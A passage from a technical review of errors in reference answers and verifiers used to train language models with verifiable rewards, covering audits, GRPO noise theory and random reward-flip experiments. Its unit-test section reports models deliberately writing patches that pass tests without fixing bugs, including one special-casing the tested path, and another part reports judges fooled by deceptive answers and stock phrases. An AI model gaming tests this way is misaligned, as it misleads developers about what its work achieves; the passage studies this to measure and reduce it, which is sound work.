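Yuan and colleagues tested their reference answers in supervised fine-tuning. They started with 12,349 science questions with solutions by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and kept the 7,646 whose solutions agreed with the reference answer. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 32.15 on GPQA-Diamond after training on the filtered set and 31.82 after training on the unfiltered one. On MMLU-Pro the scores were 50.06 and 49.92. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that the reference answers are useful, but the difference on GPQA-Diamond is less than one question. Training on either set barely changed the model's starting scores (31.82 on GPQA-Diamond and 49.79 on MMLU-Pro), so the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit.

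Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, argue that textbooks are a more reliable source than the web, which increasingly contains machine-written text. They extracted 652,000 questions with answers from university textbooks and had a language model complete the explanations using the source text. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 58.3 over 14 tests after fine-tuning on this set, compared with 57.4 after fine-tuning on a larger set from NaturalReasoning. When the easiest and the most suspect questions were removed from NaturalReasoning, the model trained on the rest averaged 57.2, no better than one trained on a random selection of the same size (57.4).

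For 55,000 hard textbook problems, the average was 58.33 with the completed textbook answers and 58.28 with solutions that the language model wrote without seeing the book. When a strong model writes the solutions, a trustworthy source seems to give at most a small advantage, though this last test changed only a small part of the data.

### Answers that no person wrote

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, used no human-written answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote graduate-level questions in mathematics and physics and answered each one eight times. The team kept a question if the model judged at least five of its answers equivalent, and used the majority answer as the reference. The resulting Principia Collection has about 249,000 questions whose answers are equations, matrices and other expressions that are hard to compare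 with rules. Majority voting removes occasional mistakes but keeps any that the model makes consistently.

They trained Qwen3-4B on this collection and, separately, on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems with published answers. They used three verifiers with each dataset. The table gives the average score over eight tests.

| Verifier | DeepScaleR | Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| No training (base model) | 13.3 | 13.3 |
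| Rule-based | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-Reasoner's verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the model's own majority answers worked about as well as published ones. The Principia Collection's small lead came from the team's own benchmark, which requires the same types of answer. On the other four tests, DeepScaleR was ahead by about half a point.

The choice of verifier mattered far more. Training on the same questions and reference answers from the Principia Collection produced averages from 9.5 to 31.8, depending on the verifier. General-Reasoner's verifier, which had worked well on short web answers, left the model worse than before training, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 12.5 to 0.4. The verifier may have accepted wrong expressions that the model then learned to produce, since rejecting correct answers would, on its own, more likely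 have slowed learning than reversed it.

*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) turns text into multiple-choice questions so that a program can check answers by comparing option letters. A language model removes a key passage from a textbook solution or web page and writes plausible but wrong alternatives, and the model being trained has to pick the original. If the source was wrong, the "correct" option is wrong too. For a 4B Qwen model that had stopped improving on its existing training data, adding the new questions raised its average over 15 tests by 2.3 points, while continuing on the old data lowered it by 0.8. In a similarly trained 1.5B model, only about a quarter of the old questions still produced a mixture of right and wrong responses. Fresh silver data can therefore help a model more than cleaner data it has exhausted.

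### What developers disclose

Public descriptions of training data often claim a standard of quality without giving the evidence needed to check it. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), a report on a trillion-parameter model, describes its mathematics solutions as rigorous and verifiable and its programming solutions as verified. Its science questions come from crowdsourcing, and the developers converted multiple-choice questions to an open format, which makes answers harder to compare. None of these descriptions includes an error rate for the reference answers.

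Other projects describe their procedures in more detail, but those procedures may still introduce errors. *LongRLVR* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about long documents, had one Qwen model write the questions and answers and then grade them, and kept only pairs graded above 9 out of 10. A model that misreads a document when writing an answer may well misread it again when grading. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) used 773,000 Chinese questions and answers licensed from educational websites and had a small OpenAI model translate them into English. Translation can introduce errors even where the original answer was right.

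## Audits of reference answers and verifiers

Most of the available error rates come from outside audits, because developers rarely publish their own. The rates range from almost zero to more than half, partly because auditors measure different things. Some count wrong reference answers, others count wrong verdicts by the verifier, and a few count the tasks on which an attacker can get a wrong response accepted.

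### Reference answers

The highest error rate comes from data that people wrote. BIRD is a widely used collection of questions about databases, each paired with a SQL query that should retrieve the answer. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, drew 600 items from its training set. One author proposed corrections, a second checked them, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 items, or 62%, with a sampling error of about ±4 percentage points. SQL queries are long and the questions are often ambiguous, so this rate probably doesn't apply to datasets with short answers.

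Audits of short factual answers find far fewer errors. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) includes a hand check of 100 reference answers from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions from the web. Three answers were wrong, and five more left out an acceptable alternative. The sample was not random, and all three wrong answers were among the 25 of the 100 questions that the model had clearly failed, a rate of 12%. Wrong references seem to be more common among questions that look hard.

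For *CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for systems that look up information before they answer, reviewers checked the reference answers and corrected 5%. They then rechecked questions where simple systems disagreed with the reference, and updated another 2%. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), people answered 1,000 benchmark questions afresh, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the new answers as wrong. Fifteen of these were correct, and 13 were mistakes by the person answering. In the other 28 cases (2.8% of the questions), the reference answer may have been wrong.

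People wrote or reviewed the answers in both benchmarks, so an error rate of 3% to 7% is probably typical of carefully prepared gold data. There appears to be no comparable hand audit of WebInstruct or of textbook answers. The earlier estimates that around half of WebInstruct's answers are wrong come from a language model's judgments.

Incomplete references are harder to notice than wrong ones. Zhu and Kang found many in a dataset of supposedly wrong answers, which other researchers had built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures on DeepScaleR problems. Of the first 20 answers they checked, 8 were correct. They then asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, used rules to compare the "wrong" answers with that list, and had GPT-5 judge those that still looked wrong. This removed 16.4% of the dataset, 9.0% because the reference lacked a valid answer and the rest because equal answers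 had not been recognised as equal. The dataset contained only answers that had already failed a comparison, so incomplete references are presumably less common in DeepScaleR as a whole.

### Rule-based verifiers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three common rule-based verifiers on four mathematics datasets and on WebInstruct-verified, the web questions from *General-Reasoner*. GPT-4o judged whether each response agreed with the reference answer. Two people labelled 1,000 of the same examples, and their agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The table shows recall, the share of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's correct responses that the verifier accepted.

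| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Recall, the share of correct responses that a verifier accepted, averaged 0.86 to 0.93 on the mathematics datasets, depending on the verifier, but was 0.35 to 0.58 on the web questions. Precision, the share of accepted responses that were correct, was at least 0.99 on mathematics and 0.98 on the web questions. One rejected response gave an angle as 45° where the reference answer was π/4, the same angle in radians.

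These figures leave out errors caused by wrong references, because GPT-4o took the reference answer as given. If a share w of the references is wrong and the comparison has recall r, the verifier rewards roughly (1 − w) × r of the correct responses. If a fifth of the references are wrong and recall is 0.9, that is 72%, so the false negative rate rises from 10% to 28%.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined only rejected answers. They sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and collected 226,000 that a rule-based verifier had rejected even though they contained a readable final answer. Two language models re-examined these and agreed that 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. A hand check of 200 of those found one mistake. The most common causes of these wrongful rejections were ordinary words in an answer, formatting, and differences in notation, such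 as an interval where the reference had an inequality.

The 38.5% is a share of rejections, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. Xu and colleagues sampled about a million responses. If nearly all of them had a readable answer, the verifier accepted some 774,000 and wrongly rejected about 87,000 of 861,000 correct ones, a false negative rate of 10%. That fits well with the recall that Huang and colleagues measured on mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, the rule-based verifier in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had a similar rate on MATH-500, with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives.

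How often a verifier rejects correct answers depends heavily on the program and its settings. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested this without human labels by rewriting 4,990 trusted answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and submitting them to four verifiers. Any rejection is a proven false negative. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that they were designed to handle. Two of the four were configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. With the library's default settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures.

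These variants appear at different rates in real responses, so Xin's figures show where a verifier fails but not how often it fails in training. They also show that many false negatives are easy to fix. Some developers run such checks themselves. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a team examining several verifiers by hand on a small set of problems and dropping two.

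### Model-based verifiers

Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues' language-model judge had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a false negative rate of 16.2% on MATH-500. Its Youden's index J is therefore 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or 0.50, compared with 0.90 for the rule-based verifier on the same test.

The judges that Huang and colleagues tested did much better overall. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of their mathematics datasets, ten small judges had a precision of 0.94 to 0.99. But precision ranged from 0.52 to 0.91 on the responses that the rule-based Math-Verify had not accepted, which is where a judge is most useful. Almost half of the responses that the weakest judge accepted from this group were wrong. *General-Reasoner*'s verifier was among the best, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.84 on these responses.

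A verifier's error rate on ordinary responses is also a poor guide to its error rate on unusual ones. Huang and colleagues submitted wrong answers in 13 deceptive styles, and one judge accepted 77.9% of those that came with an explanation. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

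### Unit tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from open-source projects, and a patch passes if it satisfies the project's tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 try to write patches that pass without solving the problem. To confirm that a patch was wrong, Rajan ran it beside the project's own fix and looked for differences in behaviour. Wrong patches passed the tests on 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4% (95% interval 13% to 36%). The comparison ruled out three further tasks on which the model had merely reproduced the project's fix. Including them would have raised the figure to 28.6%. Gupta and Joshi cite 28.5% from an earlier version of the paper.

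A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 57.8% of the same tasks. The figure therefore measures how far the tests can be fooled, and ordinary models fool them less often. Rajan also examined 873 patches that differed from the reference fix but had passed their tests and gone into a coding model's training data. A language-model review judged 6.9% of them wrong, and other reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. In a second training set the figure was 5.4%. No person labelled any of these patches. One of the patches judged wrong contained a special case for the exact path the test checked.

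Tests can also reject correct work. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least 59.4% of which had tests that rejected correct solutions. The share across the whole benchmark is probably lower, since the audited tasks were hard ones.

More tests don't produce a perfect standard either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared the original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, with an extended version that has about 105 tests per task instead of about 3. Zhang inspected 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests during training but failed the extended ones. Only 48% (interval 36% to 61%) contained a real error, so an auditor who trusted the extended tests would have counted about twice as many false positives as there were.

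### Why rules mostly reject and judges mostly accept

A rule-based verifier rejects by default any answer it can't match with the reference, including text it can't parse. Correct answers can be written in more forms than the rules cover, so the verifier rejects some of them. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, because normalizing spaces and fractions rarely turns a wrong answer into the right one. Unit tests accept a program by default unless they find a failure. They check only a limited number of inputs, so a program that fails only on other inputs still passes.

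A language-model judge has no fixed default verdict. It can recognise forms of an answer that no rule covers, but the text around a wrong answer can make it more likely to accept that answer. Some of its false negatives occur because it fails to follow the mathematics that connects two forms of an answer.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what a verifier checks and who built it, and the exceptions support this. One of Xin's rule-based verifiers allowed a relative error of 0.01% in numbers, so it accepted all answers that were off by one if the reference was 10,000 or more and rejected them otherwise. Tests become too strict when they require one particular implementation. Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to catch wrong patches also failed the correct one. Gupta and Joshi also discuss AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that accepted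 only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A reward model gives a score, so a high cut-off for acceptance could produce this pattern.

### An audit worked by hand

To check how well a verifier works on a batch of web questions, a developer can draw 200 questions at random and take one response to each from the model about to be trained. Sampling several responses per question would save effort but add little information, because verifier errors often repeat across responses to the same question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures on eight such responses. At that level, 200 responses to 25 questions provide only as much information as 200 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 42, independent responses.

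Two people then solve each question without seeing the reference answer or the verdict, and decide whether the response is correct. If they started from the reference, they would miss its mistakes. The counts might look like this:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct response** | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| **Wrong response** | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| **Total** | 102 | 98 | 200 |

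The false negative rate is 24/120, or 20%, and the false positive rate is 6/80, or 7.5%. J is 1 − 0.20 − 0.075 = 0.725. The Wilson interval, which Xin also used, shows how uncertain each rate is. For a rate p measured on n responses, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The false negative rate lies between 13.8% and 28.0%, and the false positive rate between 3.5% and 15.4%. The second interval is wide in relation to the rate because the sample contains only 80 wrong responses. Narrowing it to 2 points either way would take about 670.

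Even if the verifier had accepted none of the 80 wrong responses, its false positive rate could be above zero. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3/n, or 3.75% here. Zhu and Kang used the same reasoning to conclude that their judge's error rate was at most 3% after they found no errors in 100 of its verdicts.

The table also shows why published figures are hard to compare. Precision here is 96/102, or 94%, and 24 of the 98 rejected responses (24%) were correct. If a weaker model got only 40 of the 200 questions right and the verifier kept the same two error rates, the verifier would accept 32 correct and 12 wrong responses. Precision would fall to 73%, and only 8 of 156 rejected responses (5%) would be correct. The two error rates are better figures to report because, unlike precision and the share of rejected responses that are correct, they don't depend directly on the model's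 accuracy.

Last, the developer should go through the 30 errors and record whether each came from a wrong reference or a faulty comparison. New rules can fix only the comparison errors, such as mishandled units.

### What a fixed audit misses

An audit done before training covers only the responses the model writes at that point, and training changes those responses. Huang and colleagues found that verifiers had lower recall on responses from stronger models, apparently because these models solve harder problems, whose answers are more difficult to match.

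The clearest evidence of a shift comes from judges that see no reference answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (*Variation in Verification*, 2025) had 15 language models judge one another's responses and found that errors by strong models were harder to detect. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong responses that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the responses improved. The judges also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A reference answer should make a judge rely less on its own ability to solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi treat a similar shift in reference-based verifiers as a hypothesis.

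Error rates don't always grow during training. Zhang tracked false positives from MBPP's original tests over 400 training steps and saw no increase in two model families and a decline in a third. An audit before training, with 16 sampled programs per task, also predicted well which tasks would produce false positives. But the models were small and the tasks were short.

Wrong answers that the verifier accepts also raise the reward, so a rising reward can't reveal them. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that the observations available during training are not, in general, enough to detect these errors, so detecting them requires outside information about correctness. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, comparing its rewards with the verifier's on 1,000 training questions sampled at each checkpoint. One judge they had fine-tuned had improved in both precision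 and recall in the fixed audit, but its verdicts drifted away from GPT-4o's after about 450 training iterations.

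## What theory predicts, and experiments that flip rewards at random

Theory predicts that when a verifier's errors are random, depending only on whether a response is correct, training improves the model as long as J is above zero. J is above zero when the verifier rewards a larger share of correct responses than of wrong ones. A smaller positive J makes the improvement slower.

Several teams have tested the theory by taking an accurate verifier and reversing some of its rewards at random. The direction of learning has mostly matched the theory's predictions. The errors have lowered scores by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points, depending largely on how the teams trained their models.

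### From error rates to advantages

J is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct responses that the verifier rewards, minus the false positive rate (FPR). Let c be 1 if a response is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With random errors, the expected reward is

E[r] = FPR + J × c

A wrong response therefore receives an average reward of FPR, and a correct one receives FPR + J, which equals TPR. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. This removes FPR, which is part of every expected reward, and leaves only the term with J, which differs between correct and wrong responses.

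If a share a of the responses to a question is correct, the average reward is q = FPR + J × a. On average, a correct response earns J × (1 − a) more than this and a wrong one earns J × a less, which makes a difference of J. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for rewards of 1 and 0 is σ = √(q(1 − q)). The expected gap in advantage between a correct and a wrong response is therefore

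gap = J / σ

The table applies this to a question that the model answers correctly half the time.

| Verifier | TPR | FPR | J | q | σ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Mildly noisy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Very noisy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.6 |

The gap without noise matches the advantages of +1 and −1 in the falling stone example. The very noisy verifier shrinks that gap by more than two thirds, although it rewards correct responses twice as often as wrong ones.

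The formula applies to very large groups. In a small group, the sampled responses may by chance be all correct or all wrong, and then the model learns nothing from them. The exact gap is J × s / (q(1 − q)), where s is the standard deviation of a group's rewards, averaged over many groups. With a clean verifier and 50% accuracy, the gap is 1.86 in groups of eight and 1.62 in groups of four.

This result builds on older work on learning from mislabelled examples. In *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), Angluin and Laird studied yes-or-no labels that flip at random with a fixed probability p. They proved that a learner can still find a nearly correct rule if p is below one half, but their bound on the number of examples it needs grows with 1/(1 − 2p)². The term 1 − 2p equals J when both error rates are p. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues allowed a different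 error rate for each label but required the two rates to add up to less than 1, which is equivalent to J > 0.

### How the share of wrong responses changes

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap in an equation that describes the whole course of training. In the simplest case, the model has two possible responses to each question, one correct and one wrong, and p is the probability of the wrong one. Training changes p through its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which runs from minus to plus infinity as p goes from 0 to 1.

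One training step changes the logit by the learning rate η times the gap times p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) appears because GRPO can compare correct and wrong responses only if the model produces both. Converting the change in the logit back into a change in p brings in p(1 − p) a second time, so

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

If the model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes doesn't, every factor except J is positive. The sign of J therefore decides between three regimes:

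- If J is above 0, the share of wrong responses falls towards zero and the model learns.
- If J is 0, accuracy has no tendency to rise or fall and only drifts with the chance of sampling.
- If J is below 0, the share of wrong responses grows until the model is nearly always wrong.

The paper's title refers to the first regime, in which noise changes the rate of learning but not the fate of the model. Integrating the equation shows that raising accuracy from 50% to 90% takes about 1.4 times as long with the mildly noisy verifier as with the clean one, and about 4.1 times as long with the very noisy one. These factors are slightly larger than 1/J because of how the advantages are scaled. As accuracy rises, a clean verifier's rewards become more uniform, and their smaller standard deviation enlarges the advantages. Noise keeps the rewards more varied, so the advantages grow less.

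The equation also shows that a question gives no useful signal if the model never solves it, because p = 1 makes the factor (1 − p)² zero. A clean verifier then rewards nothing, so all advantages are zero. A verifier with false positives rewards some of the wrong responses, and training makes those more likely. If the errors are random, these updates have no consistent direction, but they still disturb the model. With a clean verifier, accuracy changes fastest at 50% and about a fifth as fast at 10% or 90%.

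### What the equation assumes

The equation treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all questions, so progress or damage on one can spread to others. It also assumes that training steps are small, and that the verifier has a single error rate for correct responses and a single one for wrong responses. A text-matching verifier that always rejects "72 km/h" violates the last assumption.

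The equation describes only average behaviour. Random errors cancel out over many responses, but a single training step uses a limited number of responses. At J = 0.2, the average signal is a fifth as strong, but Angluin and Laird's bound requires 25 times as many examples. A noisy run can therefore be unstable even if its average direction is right.

A further assumption is that training has no KL penalty. Developers often add this penalty to keep the model's output probabilities close to those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. Rad and colleagues represent it with a second term, which pulls p back towards its reference value p_ref:

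−β × p(1 − p) × [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p_ref/(1 − p_ref))]

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Accuracy stops rising when the effect of the penalty balances that of the rewards, which happens at a lower accuracy when the rewards are weaker. Suppose the reference model is right half the time and η is ten times β. Accuracy then settles at about 93% with the clean verifier, 89% with the mildly noisy one and 75% with the very noisy one. Longer training can't close these gaps, so random errors do change the final result when there is a KL penalty.

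### Testing the three regimes on code

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used GRPO with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. Unit tests checked whether each program was correct, and the team reversed verdicts at random, at a set rate for each kind of error. They trained the model five times under each condition, each time for two passes over 10,239 problems. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems. The model solved 12.8% of these before this training.

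| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8 | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6 | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0 | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6 | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4 | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2 | −12.6 |

The signs of the changes match the prediction. The model improved whenever J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and lost nearly all its ability when J was slightly negative. The size of the gains also fits, since the run at J = 0.7 achieved 73% of the gain from clean rewards.

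The experiment gives less support to the claim that noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged. All runs stopped after 1,410 steps, which Rad and colleagues concede is too short to show where accuracy would settle. At that step, a noisy run that would eventually catch up could look the same as one that had levelled off at a lower accuracy.

The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than the equation implies. At the model's starting accuracy, the gap in advantage under that verifier is about a fifteenth of the gap under a clean one, yet the model lost more accuracy than clean training gained. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer responses, which hit the length limit and received no reward even when they were heading toward a correct answer. That would have lowered J further. The collapse could also have sped up because a habit that breaks the program for one question,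 such as leaving out a required line, breaks many others.

### Flipping whole groups and single responses

Two experiments can have the same error rates but different effects if the errors are distributed differently across responses. Suppose the four responses to the stone question should receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. If an error reverses the whole group, the rewards become 0, 0, 1 and 1, and every advantage changes sign. If it reverses only the first reward, they become 0, 1, 0 and 0. The second response then gets an advantage of +1.73, while the first gets the same advantage as the two wrong ones.

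Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared such errors on MBPP, the set of short programming tasks. Each task has three unit tests, and the reward is the share that a program passes. A response without a properly marked code block receives −0.25, which the random errors do not change. The table shows each model's best score on 90 validation problems when 10% of results were reversed at different levels. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 48.7 and GLM4-9B scored 60.9.

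| What each error reverses | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean verifier) | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All results for a group of responses | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All results for a single response | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| One test's result for a single response | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Errors that affected a whole group lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, while errors in single responses lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6. Most noisy conditions had only one or two runs, but the pattern was the same for both models.

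The formula for the gap helps explain this. Reversing all the rewards in a group leaves their standard deviation unchanged, so the average advantage is exactly (1 − 2p) times the clean one, where p is now the probability of a reversal. Errors in single responses also change the standard deviation. At 50% accuracy this makes no difference, and a 10% error rate reduces the gap from 2.0 to 1.6 in both cases. At 90% accuracy, the clean gap is 3.3. Reversing 10% of groups reduces it to 2.7, while reversing 10% of single responses reduces it to 2.1.

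Groups in which every response is correct add to the problem. A clean verifier gives these responses equal rewards, so they cause no update, and reversing the whole group's rewards doesn't change that. But if errors hit each response independently at a 10% rate, 81% of such groups would contain at least one wrongly rejected response, given the 16 responses per task that Plesner and colleagues sampled. If there is exactly one, its advantage is −3.87, so training strongly penalizes a correct program. All-correct groups become more common as the model improves.

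The team also varied the share of reversed groups for Qwen3-8B, with three to six runs at each level. Averaged over two fixed checkpoints late in training, the score stayed within 1 point of the clean result with up to 20% of groups reversed and was 2.0 points lower at 30%. The best score was 8.3 points lower than the clean one at 40% and 30.1 points lower at 50%. The uncertainty is considerable, since the 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 90 test problems.

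Even at 50% noise, where J is zero, the best score averaged 59.9, compared with 48.7 for the untrained model. The penalty for a missing code block can account for this gain, because it still applied despite the noise and could teach the model to format its code properly. Part of the improvement at every noise level may therefore be better formatting.

The design also gave the errors an unusually good chance to cancel out. MBPP has only 374 training tasks, so each task came up about 33 times over 260 steps of 48 tasks. The program drew new errors each time, whereas a wrong reference answer produces the same error every time its task comes up.

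A small test with science questions is consistent with the coding results. Qwen3-8B reached 60.0% on GPQA-Diamond after clean training, 60.4% with rewards reversed in 5% of groups, and 60.3% with rewards reversed in 30%. The test adds little evidence because clean training improved the score by only 6 points and each condition had one run.

### Random flips in mathematics

The best-known result on random flips comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and, for a chosen share of questions, reversed the rewards of all four responses. With 40% of questions reversed, J is only 0.2, but the model still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50%, training failed. The team calls this a collapse, but Gupta and Joshi interpret it as the failure to learn that the theory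 predicts at J = 0.

Both scores are the highest of their runs. Lv and colleagues report an improvement from about 5% to 72%, but Akter and colleagues measured 48.3% for the same untrained model on the same test. Much of the improvement was therefore probably the model learning to put its answer where the program could find it. The low starting score makes the noisy run look better than it was, because it achieved 95% of the clean gain measured from 5% but only 86% measured from 48.3%.

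Correct answers may also have mattered less than usual in this setting. When Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for phrases such as "first I need to", without checking any answers, it briefly reached 70.21%. A model that reaches 72% with a noisy reward may therefore not have learned much from that reward about which answers are correct.

Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected errors in single responses to slow learning without affecting the final result much. The MBPP results suggest otherwise, and so does a mathematics experiment in *VIMPO* (Kang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and reversed 25% of individual rewards, which gives a J of 0.5. The model averaged 32.2 over four mathematics tests, compared with 37.4 after clean training and 21.1 before training. It scored 4.4 points lower than the cleanly trained model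 on MATH-500 and about 6 points lower on each of the two harder AIME competitions.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of the noise, because Kang and colleagues stopped the noisy run after 200 steps but let the clean run finish. They also ran each condition only once. VIMPO, their proposed alternative to GRPO, lost 3.6 points under the same unequal conditions, so the training algorithm may affect how much noise a model tolerates.

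### Why false positives cost more at the same J

In Rad's experiment, two verifiers had a J of 0.3. Accuracy was 16.0% with the one that made only false negatives and 14.6% with the one that made only false positives. Since J was the same, something else must explain the difference, and the standard deviation is a likely candidate.

At the model's starting accuracy of 12.8%, the verifier with false negatives rewards only 3.8% of responses, all of them correct programs. The standard deviation is therefore 0.19, and the gap is 0.3/0.19, or about 1.6. The verifier with false positives rewards 74% of responses, most of them wrong programs, which gives a standard deviation of 0.44 and a gap of only 0.7.

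This calculation assumes large groups, but the experiment used groups of eight. At that size, the verifier with false negatives gives no reward to nearly three quarters of the groups, so the model learns nothing from them. The exact formula for groups of eight gives gaps of 0.75 and 0.60. False positives are still predicted to be worse, but by a smaller margin, which fits the modest difference in the results.

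Questions that the model never solves probably widen the difference, and a model that starts at 12.8% is likely to have many of them. Without false positives, these questions cause no updates. With a false positive rate of 70%, 94% of their groups contain both rewarded and unrewarded responses, even though every response is wrong. These groups update the model but provide no information about correctness.

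The order should reverse for a model that is usually right. At 87.2% accuracy, the same formulas give a larger gap for the verifier with false positives than for the one with false negatives. False negatives are then more harmful because they penalise correct responses, which make up most of each group.

Rad and colleagues instead relate the result to the end of training. Their equation predicts that the share of wrong responses eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the verifier makes no false negatives, and only in proportion to 1/t if it does. By this prediction, the verifier with false positives should do better, but it did worse in the experiment. The prediction applies when accuracy is close to perfect, and these models solved about 15% of the problems.

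Plesner's team also tried 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, but their method couldn't separate the effects of the two errors. Each false negative event rejected all correct responses in a group, leaving every reward at 0, and each false positive event accepted all wrong responses, leaving every reward at 1. All advantages were zero in both cases, so the two kinds of error had the same effect on training, apart from the formatting penalty. The team therefore draws no conclusion about which is worse.

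The evidence that false positives do more harm comes mainly from one pair of conditions with one small model, and it covers only random errors.

### Why the reported losses differ so much

The largest losses come from *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025). According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors in individual rewards lowered the scores of the models in that paper by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. The table shows how much of the improvement from clean rewards remained in the other experiments, none of which used a KL penalty.

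| Experiment | What each error reverses | J | Passes over the data | Share of clean gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues, code | Single responses | 0.7 | 2 | 73% |
| Kang and colleagues, mathematics | Single responses | 0.5 | About a third | 68% |
| Plesner and colleagues, code (Qwen3-8B) | Single responses | 0.8 | About 33 | 91% |
| Plesner and colleagues, code (Qwen3-8B) | Whole groups | 0.2 | About 33 | 80% |
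| Lv and colleagues, mathematics | Whole questions | 0.2 | About a third | 95% |

The training budget explains part of the variation. When training stops early, a delay looks like a permanent loss. The equation predicts that in the time training with a clean verifier takes to raise accuracy from 50% to 90%, training with the very noisy verifier raises it only to about 68%. Rad's and Kang's noisy runs were short, and they kept the smallest shares of the clean gain. Plesner's runs had much longer to make up a delay. Lv's run was also short, but its 95% includes the large early improvement in formatting.

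El Mansouri's team trained for a fixed number of passes and used a KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi point out that large drops in accuracy are consistent with the theory under these conditions, because with the penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on J. A longer run might therefore have recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

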